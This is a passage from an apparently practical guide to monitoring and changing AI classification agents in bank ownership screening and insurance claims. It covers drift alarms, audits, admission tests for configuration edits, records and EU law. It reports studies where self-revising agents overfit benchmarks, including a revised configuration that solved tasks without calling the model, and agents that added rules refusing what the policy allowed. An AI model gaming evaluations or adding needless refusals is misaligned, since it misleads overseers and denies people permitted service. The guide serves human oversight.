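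Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, then review outputs slowly for errors and omissions. This advice is easy to follow and worth following, although the team did not test whether it leads to more reliable scores. The bank can get some evidence of its own by finding files whose labels differ under the old and revised criteria, then asking investigators who haven't seen the agent's rationales which label better fits the rule's purpose.

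If the revision stands, the bank needs to check the old labels against it. Suppose the investigator began counting options at file 700 of 1,900. The first 699 files follow one rule and the rest another, so the agent will appear to make errors on files where only the labelling changed. The bank should search the earlier files for options and have people regrade those files without seeing the old labels. Graders who see them can keep applying the outdated rule, as when one of Shankar's participants twice marked an answer bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. The bank may also need to review real customers it cleared under the earlier reading.

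Standards can also change without anyone revising them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated ideas in two waves, and their rating of the same control idea rose by 0.44 points between waves. Ratings of the AI's ideas also rose after the team tuned its AI evaluator to the first wave's ratings, but this apparent improvement disappeared when the team subtracted each person's change on the control idea.

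Rarity also affects people's judgments. They usually report fewer targets when targets are rare, but in some experiments they report more. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, the direction can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect in which people counted milder symptoms as illness when clear ones became less common. If the bank sees fewer hidden owners next year, its investigators could therefore become either stricter or more lenient. The bank can find out which by having them classify old files again.

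### How an anchor set reveals a changed model

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method for companies that use one language model, called a judge, to score the answers of another. If the scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. The bank has the same problem, because a shift in its agent's classifications could come from a change in its customers or in the agent.

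Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of anchor files, and those labels never change. The agent then labels every anchor, and the bank records the average gap between the agent's labels and the human ones. During monitoring, the agent relabels one randomly chosen anchor after, say, every five new customers, and software checks whether the gap has changed.

A change in the mix of customers doesn't affect the gap, because new customers can't alter an old file, and neither does a reviewer becoming more lenient. Only a change in the agent can affect it, provided the bank saves the registry records for each anchor and has the agent's tools return the saved copies. If the gap changes while the agent's configuration stays the same, the cause must be the model.

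As in the rest of the reference set, the anchors' labels have to come from people, not other models. The bank also shouldn't use the anchors to improve its prompts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that repeated tuning on a fixed test set can raise the score on that set without improving results on new cases.

### An alarm that allows constant checking

Li's alarm works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each anchor that the agent has changed. The odds are fair as long as the agent stays the same, so the gambler gains nothing on average. In that case, the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, no matter how often anyone checks it. If the total does reach 40, the agent has probably changed.

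For each anchor, the gap is g = (a − h + 1) / 2, where a is the agent's label and h is the human label, with 1 for flag and 0 for clear. The gap is 0.5 if the labels agree and 0 if the agent misses a flag. The software multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(b − g), where b is the average gap at the start and λ is the size of the bet. It sets λ from earlier results only, and keeps it small enough that the money can't become negative. A second bet uses g − b to detect a change in the opposite direction.

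If the test uses only the anchors that should be flagged, and the agent originally missed 10 per cent of them, then b is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.45. With λ set to 1, each miss multiplies the money by 1.45 and each correct flag multiplies it by 0.95, so the average multiplier at the original error rate is exactly 1. After ten anchors, the gambler has 0.91 times the starting money if the agent missed one, and 2.13 times if it missed three. If the missed-flag rate doubles to 20 per cent, the money will typically reach 40 times its starting amount after about 110 of these anchors.

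Li sets the alarm at 2R / α, where R is the number of separate scores and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. The bank should bet separately on the anchors that should be flagged and those that should be cleared, because extra misses and extra wrong flags could cancel out in a combined average. With R = 2 and α = 0.10, the alarm goes off at 40. If half the anchors should be flagged and the agent relabels one anchor after every five customers, the bank would detect the doubling after roughly 1,100 customers.

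The method assumes that b is exact. If an agent's labels vary between runs, establishing b requires several runs per anchor. Otherwise, the alarm may respond to an error in b.

### How well it worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries that people had already rated. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. In another, the same model received a stricter prompt.

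| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected, 200 anchors, one after every 5 items | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| New model detected, 50 anchors, one after every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt correctly attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False anchor alarms when nothing changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False alarms from a common alternative | 75% | 67% |

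The alternative is a rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard practice. After every new anchor, it checks whether recent gaps differ from the starting average. Each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of checks. An older method, Page–Hinkley, kept false alarms to 8 per cent or less but detected the new model in only 8 per cent of runs on chatbot answers and 40 per cent on summaries.

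Attributing a change to the judge or the chatbot requires a second alarm, based on the ordinary scores. A stricter judge lowers those scores too, so the second alarm can go off first and the change can be wrongly attributed to the chatbot. Li's rule therefore delays the verdict for a set number of items to see whether the anchors also raise an alarm. On chatbot answers, a wait of 50 items gave the wrong verdict in 29 of 120 runs, and a wait of 300 reduced this to 10. Half of these runs also had a real fault in the chatbot, and "judge" counts as the correct verdict there too. Whoever repairs the judge therefore has to check the chatbot again.

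A small anchor set can be almost useless to the bank for detecting a subtle change. Even the large set needed a median of about 500 items to detect the new model. Li also pooled all topics, so a change that affected only one kind of case, such as trusts, would be harder to detect. If the official rule changes, the frozen labels become outdated, so people have to relabel the affected anchors and the bank has to recalculate b.

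### What reviewing the flags can't reveal

Anchors test the agent on old files, but the bank also needs to know how many hidden owners the agent misses among new customers. When the bank ran the agent on 10,000 customers, investigators reviewed all 670 flags and found the 490 that were wrong. The 20 misses were among the 9,330 cleared files. If investigators check 5 per cent of those, about 467 files, they will find one miss on average, or two if misses double to 40.

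The 5 per cent audit finds too few misses in each batch to show reliably whether misses have doubled. Suppose each batch of 10,000 new customers normally has 20 misses on average, with some variation by chance. The audit will find an average of one miss per batch, or two if misses double. But it will also find two or more in 26 per cent of normal batches, and one or none in 41 per cent of batches after misses have doubled.

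Meanwhile, the figures for flags may improve. If the agent becomes more lenient, it might miss 40 hidden owners and wrongly flag only 300 honest customers. Investigators would then confirm 160 of 460 flags, or 35 per cent instead of 27, and have fewer files to read. A bank that revises its criteria only in response to overturned flags will keep making the agent more lenient.

The table shows how large a random audit would have to be. Each alarm level keeps the chance of a false alarm in each batch at about 5 per cent or less.

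| Share of cleared files checked | Files | Misses found, normal / doubled | Alarm at | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 467 | 1 / 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 20% | 1,866 | 4 / 8 | 8 | 55% |
| 50% | 4,665 | 10 / 20 | 16 | 84% |

Combining ten batches at 5 per cent would also give an 84 per cent chance, but the agent would have missed another 200 hidden owners by then.

A targeted audit requires far fewer checks. In the reference set, files with a company registered abroad as a shareholder accounted for an estimated 540 of the cleared files and half of the misses. If investigators check all 540, they will find about 10 misses normally and 20 if misses double evenly across the cleared files, the same as in a random audit of 4,665 files. They should still check 5 per cent of the other 8,790, about 440 files, because the agent could get worse on those files alone. Even then,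 a doubling of misses in that group alone would be hard to detect.

To estimate the total, the bank counts each miss from the 5 per cent sample as 20. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to control error rates. Its extension to missed flags requires that auditing can only reduce later errors, which wouldn't be true if the bank's corrections made the agent more lenient. The bank also has to choose its sampling plan before anyone sees the audit results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains that its guarantees fail if someone changes the selection after looking at the labels.

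Misses can also double when the agent hasn't changed. If the number of hidden owners rises from 200 to 400, an agent that still misses 10 per cent will miss 40 instead of 20. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) therefore measures two rates. In this example, they are the share of hidden owners the agent clears, which stays at 10 per cent, and the share of cleared customers with a hidden owner, which doubles to about 0.4 per cent. Confirmed flags help to distinguish the causes. They would rise from 180 to 360 if the number of hidden owners had doubled, but fall to 160 if the agent had started missing 40 out of 200.

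### A monitoring schedule

Each check needs a trigger and a named person who acts on it. The intervals below would suit a bank with a steady flow of customers.

| Check | How often | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent configuration | Every case | It differs from the approved version | The engineer on duty restores the approved version |
| Next-text probabilities, if available | Hourly | A lasting shift | The engineer runs the whole anchor set that day |
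| Anchor files | One after every five customers | A bet reaches 40 | The agent's manager sends new cases to people until someone finds the cause |
| Mix of new files | Weekly | The share of trusts, for example, leaves its usual range | An analyst has people label a random sample |
| Cleared files | Every 10,000 customers | 16 misses among files with a foreign shareholder | The head of investigations looks for a common cause and checks more of the other files |
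| Old files repeated for reviewers | Monthly | More labels change than in a trial run | The drafters and reviewers discuss those files |
| Laws and policies | At each official notice, and quarterly | The text of a rule changes | The compliance officer asks for new criteria, which then have to pass their own test |

Unlike Li's alarm, the audit of cleared files has no protection against the growing chance of a false alarm as more batches are checked. If each batch has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the bank has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one over twelve batches. The head of investigations should therefore treat the first alarm as a reason to check more files before anyone changes the agent.

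## Changing the labels when the criteria change

Under the bank's monitoring schedule, the compliance officer asks for new criteria when the law changes. Sometimes this only means editing one number and the examples that depend on it, as when the ownership limit rises from 25 to 30 per cent.

Suppose instead that the bank has been counting only the stake of the first company in an ownership chain, and a regulator tells it to multiply the stakes along the whole chain. If someone owns half of a company that holds 40 per cent of a customer, the bank used to count that person as a 40 per cent owner and now counts them as a 20 per cent owner. Raising the limit above 40 per cent would clear this customer, but it would also clear a customer whose owner holds 35 per cent directly. No new limit can fix this, so the bank has to change the calculation.

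### Five ways to adapt

| Method | What it can express | What a reviewer can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the written criteria | Anything people can put into words | The old and new text, side by side | The model may keep applying the old meaning |
| Relabel the examples in the prompt | Boundaries that are easier to show than to define | Every example and its label | A few examples cover few situations |
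| Relabel stored precedents | Similar boundaries, across thousands of cases | The precedents that decided a case | Precedents that nobody relabels still apply the old rule |
| Replace a step of the workflow | A calculation or search that the old step could not do | The code and its results on test cases | Someone has to translate the rule into code correctly |
| Retrain the model | Patterns that nobody can write down | Test results, but not the change itself | It is slow, and the new weights can change unrelated labels |

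Editing the text is usually the place to start, but models don't reliably follow a revised policy. The Penn State tests showed this for political texts, and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found it for images. Many rule changes need several methods together. For example, moving from first-company stakes to multiplied stakes requires new code, new text and relabelled examples.

Retraining is the hardest change to review, because nobody can tell from the new weights which rule changed. But an organisation may not have to retrain for every new policy. *SingGuard* (2026) aims for a moderation model that adapts when someone edits the policy text. It trains the model on the same content under several versions of a policy and relabels the content for each one. A post might be unsafe under one version but safe under another that adds an exemption, so the model can't succeed by memorising one label per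 post.

### Deciding by precedent

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a method that classifies a new post by a vote of similar posts that already have labels. They developed it at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. A model first reduces each post to a fixed set of fields, including its main claim, its topic and its most suspicious passages, quoted word for word. A second model converts the fields into a list of numbers, and similar posts get similar lists. Software then finds the 16 most similar posts in a labelled library.

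Each old case has its own similarity threshold and votes only if the new post is at least that similar to it. Cases whose risk is only implied have higher thresholds, so they don't affect loosely related posts. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks a tie. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

Suppose nine of the 16 cases qualify, five labelled "low risk" and four "safe", so the new post is classified as low risk. The platform then exempts factual posts about one individual, and moderators relabel two of the five low-risk cases as safe. Six of the same nine cases are now labelled "safe", so the post is classified as safe without any change to a model or prompt.

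Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A new policy with four exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives percentages averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Precision, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, old policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |
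| Examples that stay the same | 64.9 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieved examples | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

CaseLaw lost less than 2 points, while both fine-tuned models lost more than 10. The comparison may be biased in CaseLaw's favor, because the paper doesn't report whether the team retrained the fine-tuned models on the revised labels. If it didn't, their results show the effect of outdated labels and provide little evidence about retraining. CaseLaw also needed a lot of relabelling. If the policy change affected the same share of its 40,000-case library as of the rest of the data, about 8,000 cases needed new labels.

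Moderators find the affected cases by searching for keywords and for posts similar to a few examples, then relabel them by hand. Any case the search misses keeps its old label, which still counts in later decisions. The library also has to be large and balanced across labels. The average F1 was 64 per cent with 1,000 cases and 84 per cent with 40,000. It fell to 69 per cent when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest.

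A bank would find both conditions hard to meet, because only 2 per cent of its customers have a hidden owner. Precedents are also a poor way to apply a numerical limit. If two files differ only in whether a stake is 29 or 31 per cent, their text is almost identical, so much the same precedents would determine both labels. The method is better suited to boundaries that experienced people recognise but struggle to define, such as the point at which a complaint about a former partner becomes an attack on all men. A reviewer can then see exactly which old decisions produced the label.

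### A simulated change in a credit-screening rule

Whichever method the bank chooses, it needs to know before any customer is affected whether the change worked. Akhtyamov (2026) simulated a lender in this position in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*. In his design, software may revise the agent configuration, which he calls the "harness", but never the model's weights, because a reviewer can read, test and undo configuration changes.

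The simulation contains 23,000 alerts, each about a customer whose name matched an official list, a news report or a list of politically exposed people. At first, the rule flags the customer if the match is of a type that counts and the stake held through the first company is at least 25 per cent. After 70 per cent of the alerts, the rule changes in one of nine ways.

| What changes | Mild | Medium | Severe |
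|---|---|---|---|
| The ownership limit | 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
| The matches that count | Minor negative news no longer counts | No negative news counts | Domestic politicians and officials no longer count either |
| The calculation, which now multiplies stakes along the chain | 30 per cent of cases have several layers | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |

Akhtyamov ran each version ten times, for a total of 90 runs. After every 500 alerts, the software receives a list of all the wrong flags, because investigators review every flag. The list includes only a few of the missed flags, because investigators check just 5 per cent of the cleared cases. The software then proposes small edits, such as raising the limit or dropping one type of match. If nothing has worked on a type of error for three rounds, it tries replacing the whole check with another from a small library. Every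 proposal must pass an admission test, which is recorded and determines whether a change to the configuration may take effect.

### Relabelling the old cases first

The admission test runs each proposal on old cases, so the labels on those cases have to match the new rule. If the limit rises to 30 per cent, the bank's 40 old files with holdings between 25 and 30 per cent will still be labelled "flag". A configuration that applies the new rule correctly will clear them and be marked wrong on all 40, while one that ignores the new rule will get a perfect score.

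Akhtyamov added this step after a reviewer of an earlier version pointed out the problem. When he ran the test with the old labels, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that matched the correct configuration exactly.

In the simulation, a person relabels the old cases by writing the new rule as a short program, which applies it to the stored facts of every case. The bank could do the same if the limit changed, but not if the calculation changed and its old files recorded only the first company's stake, because the program would lack the other stakes it needed to multiply. Someone would have to look those up in the records as they stood at the time. People also have to regrade the affected cases when a criterion requires judgment, such as whether a project mainly benefits young people.

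A mistake in the program is dangerous because the software will search for a configuration that reproduces it. If the regulator wrote "more than 30 per cent" and the program tests for "30 per cent or more", configurations that wrongly flag owners with exactly 30 per cent will do better on the admission test. Before using the program, the bank should have a second person label about 20 files by hand, mostly from near the boundary, and compare those labels with the program's.

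### The admission test

A proposal must clearly reduce the kind of error that prompted it and cause almost no errors in cases that the current configuration gets right.

For the first condition, let n be the number of old cases where that kind of error is possible. If the problem is wrong flags, these are the cases that should be cleared. Let b be the number of errors the proposal fixes and c the number it creates. The gain is g = (b − c) / n. Some of the gain could be luck, so the test calculates a cautious lower estimate:

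g − 1.96 × √((b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³)

This lower bound must be above zero. The second condition uses C, the set of old cases, of either label, that the current configuration classifies correctly. The proposal may misclassify at most a share ε of C. Akhtyamov sets ε at 0.5 per cent.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 old cases that the new rule clears. Its agent gets 4,000 old cases right in total, mostly by flagging them. A proposed edit fixes 60 wrong flags and creates 20 new ones. The gain is 40 / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The expression under the root is 80 / 1,000,000 − 1,600 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.0000784, and its square root is 0.0089. The lower bound is 0.04 − 1.96 × 0.0089, or about 2.3 points, so the edit meets the first condition.

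If the 20 wrong flags are the only new errors, the edit breaks 20 of 4,000 correct cases, or 0.5 per cent, and just passes. If the agent also misses ten customers it used to flag, the edit breaks 30 cases, or 0.75 per cent, and fails.

The number of cases matters as well as the size of the gain. An edit that fixes six wrong flags and creates two among 100 cases also gains 4 points, but the lower bound on that gain is about −1.5 points, so the lender would need more labelled cases before it could accept the edit.

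### What the test let through

Across the 90 runs, the software proposed 7,449 changes, and 144 passed the test. None of the 144 increased errors on a second set of old cases that the test had not used. In another set of runs, Akhtyamov removed the test and accepted any change that would have reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 alerts. Of the 550 changes accepted this way, 309 were harmful, and the missed-flag rate ended above 10 per cent in 49 of the 90 runs.

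The table shows the false-positive rate, then the missed-flag rate, as percentages averaged over ten runs. Both rates are for alerts from after the software had finished adapting.

| Change | No adaptation | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, medium | 28.0 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Matches, medium | 36.9 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 79.7 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Calculation, medium | 27.4 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 32.7 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
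| Calculation, severe | 34.5 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 48.0 | 18.1 / 1.8 |

Judged by false positives alone, the software did very well without the test. The 2 per cent rate in the second row was low mainly because the software had stopped flagging most of the customers it should have flagged. Investigators saw every wrong flag but only one in 20 missed flags, so flagging less looked like an improvement.

One rejected proposal shows why the test needs its second condition. After the calculation changed, the most common visible errors were wrong flags on customers who matched an official list. The software proposed to stop counting these matches. Among 4,561 cases, this fixed 287 wrong flags and created 4, a gain of 6.2 points that easily met the first condition. But it also made the agent get 864 (12.9 per cent) of the 6,696 previously correct cases wrong, because the agent now cleared listed owners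 above the limit. After 25 rejections in that run, the software proposed multiplying the stakes. This passed the test, reducing wrong flags by 26.3 points and making only 0.31 per cent of the previously correct cases wrong.

The last row of the table shows that the test kept rejecting the correct solution in half of the runs with a severe change in the calculation, 24 times in total. This happened because Akhtyamov had built the simulation to reverse 2 per cent of labels at random.

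Suppose the old check is wrong about 2,100 of 10,000 cases. Random label reversals make 42 of these come out right by accident, and the old configuration gets 7,784 cases right in total. The correct check gets those 42 wrong because the simulation reverses the same labels again. Those 42 cases are 0.54 per cent of 7,784, slightly over the tolerance. When Akhtyamov raised the tolerance to 1 per cent for the changes in the calculation, every run found the correct solution, and the test still admitted nothing harmful.

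A fixed tolerance would work less well with a real agent, which makes different random errors on each run. If the agent errs at random on 2 per cent of cases, about 2 per cent of the correct labels will come out wrong on a rerun even if nothing has changed. A tolerance of 0.5 per cent would then reject every proposal, including one that changes nothing. The bank should first rerun the current configuration several times to see how many correct labels come out wrong by chance, and set the tolerance a little above that.

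### How far to trust the simulation

The experiment is good evidence that old labels and invisible misses can ruin an automatic update, but much weaker evidence that the test would protect a real lender. The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed, all the data are synthetic, and neither the agent nor the software proposing changes was a language model. The library also contained the right calculation from the start, so the software only had to pick it.

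The finding of no harmful admissions is also less impressive than it sounds, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The two sets of old cases came from the same source, and the same program labeled both, so a change that passed on one set was almost certain to pass on the other.

All nine rule changes made the old agent flag too many people. If a regulator lowered the limit from 25 to 20 per cent, the agent would instead miss people it should flag. Few of these errors would reach the software, so it might not propose a change. When a rule becomes stricter, the bank should write the change itself rather than wait for errors to appear.

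Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a useless change will pass by chance. With a real agent's random errors, a change that does nothing has about a 2.5 per cent chance of meeting the first condition. The software made an average of 83 proposals per run, so about two useless ones could meet it. The bank needs a final set of cases that it uses only once, after it has chosen a change.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

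Language models can already write changes of this kind. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models revised their own configurations. The team accepted an edit only if it raised the score on at least one of two groups of tasks and lowered neither. Scores rose on both groups in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the team used both groups to select the edits, so neither provides an independent check. The rule also compares only total scores, so an edit could fix ten tasks, break nine others and still pass. The team says higher-stakes changes would need a stronger test.

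Much of the improvement in such experiments may come from learning the benchmark's quirks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 cases in which automatic revision had clearly raised a score. On average, the researchers attributed at least 54 per cent of the gain to overfitting and 14 per cent to extra computation. One revised configuration had become a 503-line program that solved every task in a simulated household without calling the language model. Five of the 21 revised configurations did worse than the originals on new tasks.

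An agent also needs an outside source of correct answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's score on a set of computing tasks fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent when it revised its configuration using only its own judgment. However, some revisions carry over to new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a configuration developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on unseen tasks from 70.2 to 73.6 per cent.

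*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the bank's problem. A small model, Gemma 4 12B, served simulated airline and shop customers under a written policy that it could not change. It could only add its own rules, such as checking a flight's status before offering compensation. Of 220 proposed edits, 180 passed the initial checks, and the team kept the edits from 27 of 60 rounds of testing.

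The model's own review blocked 30 edits. For 21 of these, it found that the rule would refuse something the policy allowed. An agent that learns from its failures can therefore become too strict as well as too lenient.

The added rules raised success on separate airline tasks from 56.0 to 68.5 per cent, but an agent with the whole policy in its prompt scored 67.5 per cent without them. The team had divided the policy into documents and put the baggage allowance in the one about bookings, although the agent also needed it to change a reservation. Much of what the model wrote in the added rules made up for this division. Someone who reorganises a bank's criteria could easily leave a definition out of a document that needs it in the same way.

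In the study, using the same random seed for both configurations did not make their random errors match, so the bank has to run each file several times. When the team reran tasks it had picked because they failed, without changing anything, the success rate rose from 46.4 to 50.8 per cent. The bank should rerun the old configuration alongside the new one, or it will attribute chance improvements to the edit.

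None of these agents had to adapt to a new policy. For now, a bank whose rules change once or twice a year has little reason to let an agent write the changes, because a person can write them and the same admission test will work.

### Who writes, who approves and how to undo a change

In Akhtyamov's design, the compliance staff write the new rule, and the software only searches for a configuration that follows it. He leaves human approval to the lender and did not simulate it. The bank could sensibly have its compliance officer write the rule and the program that relabels old cases, and have an engineer prepare the new configuration. A third person should approve the configuration after reading the test results and a sample of the cases whose labels changed.

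The engineer should predict those cases in advance. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a coding agent that lists, with every edit, the tasks it expects to fix and those it expects to harm. In one example, the score rose from 10.0 to 62.5, but only one of the five predicted fixes appeared. An approver who saw the prediction as well as the score would know that the edit had worked in unexpected ways and could ask why before releasing it.

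The EU's AI Act gives some lenders another reason to settle this procedure early. Its obligations for high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring systems, apply from 2 December 2027. If such a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as a substantial modification. Akhtyamov argues that a lender could document the permitted edits and the admission test in this way, though no examiner has reviewed his argument. US regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI.

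To undo a change, the bank restores the previous version of the whole configuration, including the examples, precedents and tools. Restoring only the criteria would combine the old criteria with the new examples. The bank should then run the restored configuration on the anchor set to check that it still produces the old labels.

Undoing a change is harder when the law has changed, because the old configuration applies a rule that is no longer in force. Suppose the limit has risen from 25 to 30 per cent and the new configuration is faulty. If the bank goes back to the old one, it will wrongly flag every customer whose hidden owner holds between 25 and 30 per cent. It can use the old configuration temporarily, but it has to send those customers to an investigator who applies the new limit. The bank should work out which cases will need an investigator before the new configuration goes live.

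### People already decided under the old rule

The relabelling program can also find past applicants whose result would now be different. Suppose it finds 60 applicants whom the bank turned away in the past two years and who had a hidden owner holding between 25 and 30 per cent. What the bank owes them depends on why the rule changed.

If lawmakers raised the limit from a certain date, the earlier refusals were correct at the time. The bank could still invite the 60 applicants to apply again, since few of them will have heard about the new limit. If a court or regulator decides that the bank had misread the rule, the refusals were wrong from the start. The bank should then reopen the cases without waiting for complaints, and consider compensating applicants who lost business.

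A stricter rule raises the opposite problem. If the limit falls to 20 per cent, some existing customers will change from clear to flag. They did nothing wrong, and they may have hired staff or signed contracts because they had an account. An agent that relabels them all at once could freeze hundreds of accounts overnight. A person should review each case, and the customer should have time to supply documents or move to another bank, unless the law requires immediate action.

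For applications still open when the rule changes, the bank could apply either the rule in force on the day of the application or the one in force on the day of the decision. If the law allows either, the compliance officer should choose before the change takes effect and write the choice into the criteria. Otherwise two companies that applied on the same day could get different answers because one file took longer to read.

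## Keeping records, giving reasons and hearing appeals

The bank needed both the labels and the ownership figures in applicants' files to find the 60 it had turned away under the old ownership limit. Many organisations keep fewer records. The officials in the humanities-grants case at least left a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers, which the judge could use. Someone who contests an ordinary decision a year later needs to know the agent's answer, what it read, which version of the rule it applied and what a person did with the answer.

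In an invented case, L. Ortega, who lives in Arizona, has an MRI scan of her lower back on 20 August 2026, and the clinic sends her health insurer a claim for $1,150. The insurer pays for such scans only if the patient had at least six weeks of physiotherapy in the previous six months, unless there are warning signs such as numbness. An agent recommends refusing the claim, and the insurer's medical director does so. Ms Ortega had done seven weeks of physiotherapy in May and June, but she changed insurers on 1 July, and the agent searched only the new insurer's claims.

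### What to store for each decision

| What to store | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Claim form, 1 page; letter from Dr Shah, 2 pages; both received 24 August 2026 |
| Searches and tool responses | Physiotherapy claims, 20 February to 20 August: visits on 6 and 13 July. Membership: joined 1 July. Full responses attached |
| Tools available but not used | Request for records from a previous insurer |
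| Model | Supplier, exact version, settings, time of each call |
| Agent configuration | Version 31, full text attached |
| Criteria | Version 12; criterion 4.2 applied |
| Label | Flag |
| Rationale | "Two physiotherapy visits, a week apart; criterion 4.2 requires six weeks. The letter reports no examination." |
| Reviewer | Dr P. Lund, medical director; saw the agent's label before deciding |
| Time spent | 4 minutes; opened the claim form and both pages of the letter |
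| Changes made | Deleted the second sentence of the rationale, because the letter does describe an examination |
| Final decision | Denied, 2 September; copy of the notice attached |

The second row shows the mistake. The search covered six months, but Ms Ortega had been a member for only the last seven weeks of that period, so the insurer could not have had any claims from the spring. A reader needs both entries to notice this, because the rationale is correct that the insurer's records contain two visits.

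Ordinary software should write the record while the agent works. If the insurer asks the model to summarise its searches afterwards, the summary may omit one or misreport what came back. The software should also save the tool responses themselves, because a link to the claims database will lead to different data next year. If the supplier provides the model's reasoning text, the insurer should keep that too, since it sometimes includes an influence that is missing from the final rationale.

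The four minutes show only how long Dr Lund had the file open. Her deletion is better evidence that she read the letter.

### Proving what changed and repeating what happened

Suppose Ms Ortega's lawyer suspects that the insurer rewrote criterion 4.2 after the denial. The insurer can respond with a log that reveals tampering. The log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if even one letter of the text changes. The software calculates each record's code from the record and the previous record's code. If an employee rewrites record 7, its new code no longer matches the one used to calculate record 8's code, and a checking program detects the mismatch.

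Akhtyamov used a log of this kind in his simulated lender. The admission test wrote a record before any change took effect, and the record included the codes of the old and new configurations. All 540 logs from his experiments, containing 43,814 records in total, passed the check.

An employee who controls the whole log could still rewrite record 7 and recalculate every later code. A real insurer can guard against this by sending the latest code to an outside auditor every evening, because a rewritten log would no longer end in the code that the auditor holds. The auditor learns nothing about any patient from the code. The chain should contain only the codes of medical documents, so that the insurer can delete Dr Shah's letter when the law requires it and the rest of the log will still pass the check. The check detects only later changes, so a record that was false when the software wrote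 it will also pass.

Reproducing the agent's behaviour is a separate problem. Akhtyamov acknowledges that he confused the two in an earlier version and that reviewers pointed this out. His simulated agent was a simple program, so the same configuration always gave the same result. A hosted model can behave differently under an identical configuration because its provider has changed it, its settings have drifted or a tool has returned new data. To have a chance of repeating a run, the operator needs a fixed model version, the settings that control how the model picks its words, the saved tool responses, and a fixed set of test prompts that would reveal a change in the model. Even with all of these, the model may answer differently by chance.

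Most appeals don't require rerunning the case. The person who hears Ms Ortega's appeal can read in the saved record what the agent searched for and found. But an auditor who wants to know whether her surname affected the label has to change the name and run the case again, which is impossible once the supplier has withdrawn the model. The insurer could therefore run such tests on a sample of cases within a few weeks of each decision. It could also use an open-weight model and keep a copy of the weights, though it would lose the convenience of a hosted service and perhaps some accuracy.

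### EU law in late 2026

Annex III of the AI Act lists many of the uses of AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. They include recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed most of the duties that come with this status. According to its recitals, this was because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another delay if the standards are late again.

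| Article | What it requires | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically logs events throughout its life | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Its design lets people oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The organisation using it appoints competent overseers, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
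| 86 | That organisation explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person | 2 August 2026, but perhaps without effect until 2 December 2027 |

The summaries follow the Act's 2024 wording. Anyone who has to comply should check them against the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has published with the changes marked.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III (official text on EUR-Lex), and the right is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*). The general starting date of 2 August 2026 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*) therefore seems to apply. But the right covers only decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes those systems high-risk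 is in the postponed part. A lender could argue that no system qualifies until December 2027, while a refused borrower could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring.

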